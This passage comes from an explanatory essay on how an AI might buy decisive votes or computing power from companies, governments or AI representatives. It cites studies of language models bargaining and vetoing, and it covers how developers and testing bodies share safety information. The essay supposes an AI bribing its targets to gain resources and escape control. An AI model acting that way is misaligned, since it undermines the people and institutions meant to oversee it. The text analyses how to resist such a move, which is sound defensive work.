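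A fine is therefore a better protection if the authorities can impose it before the outcome is known. To do that, they must detect the deal early, and a law must cover it. A company that sells computing power to a customer it cannot identify may not be breaking any law.

### When the targets are AI systems

Companies and governments may leave some of these decisions to AI systems, so it matters how those systems vote. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), a language model played three representatives, each told to get the best result for its own group. One chose a plan and all three voted on it. In games where the groups' interests conflicted, 15 of 24 proposals passed under majority rule, and every one of the 15 hurt one group. Only two passed under unanimity, and both helped everyone.

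Later games used a different model under unanimity. In the final set, representatives approved all 37 plans that helped every group, and the representative who stood to lose vetoed each of the other 83. These models usually recognised when their own vote protected them. Ali did not test whether they would sell a vote that made no difference to the outcome, which is the case where a buyer can win a majority for almost nothing. The harm under majority rule came from two groups gaining at the expense of the third, without any need for bribes.

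Unequal offers may cause further trouble. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) tested language models that negotiated with one another and found that they did poorly when their positions were unequal. It also studied contracts the agents write for themselves, which might one day let AI targets bind one another to refuse the buyer's offers.

None of these results is a safe guide to how human targets would behave. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared models with people in standard economic games. Only one of twelve models matched the average human offer in the ultimatum game, and none cooperated at a typical human rate in the prisoner's dilemma. A test with AI voters could show how they respond to payments for decisive votes, but learning how people respond would require human participants.

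### How far developers and governments coordinate

Joint refusal requires targets to learn about the danger and then act together. Some arrangements help them learn about it. Shepparton News reported that AISI tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with the main developers. After security incidents in its own tests, Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to its records and staff for an initially eight-week investigation. AISI said it also intended to have METR review the July runs.

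A developer can end voluntary access when it chooses. Anthropic kept its latest Claude model out of the UK's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

Under these arrangements, participants share information but do not commit to refusing an AI's offer. To resist payments for decisive votes, the targets would need a binding pact like the committee's. A national law could impose such a pact on the developers and data centres it covers. But if the AI needed only one host, it could still go to a company in a country outside the pact.
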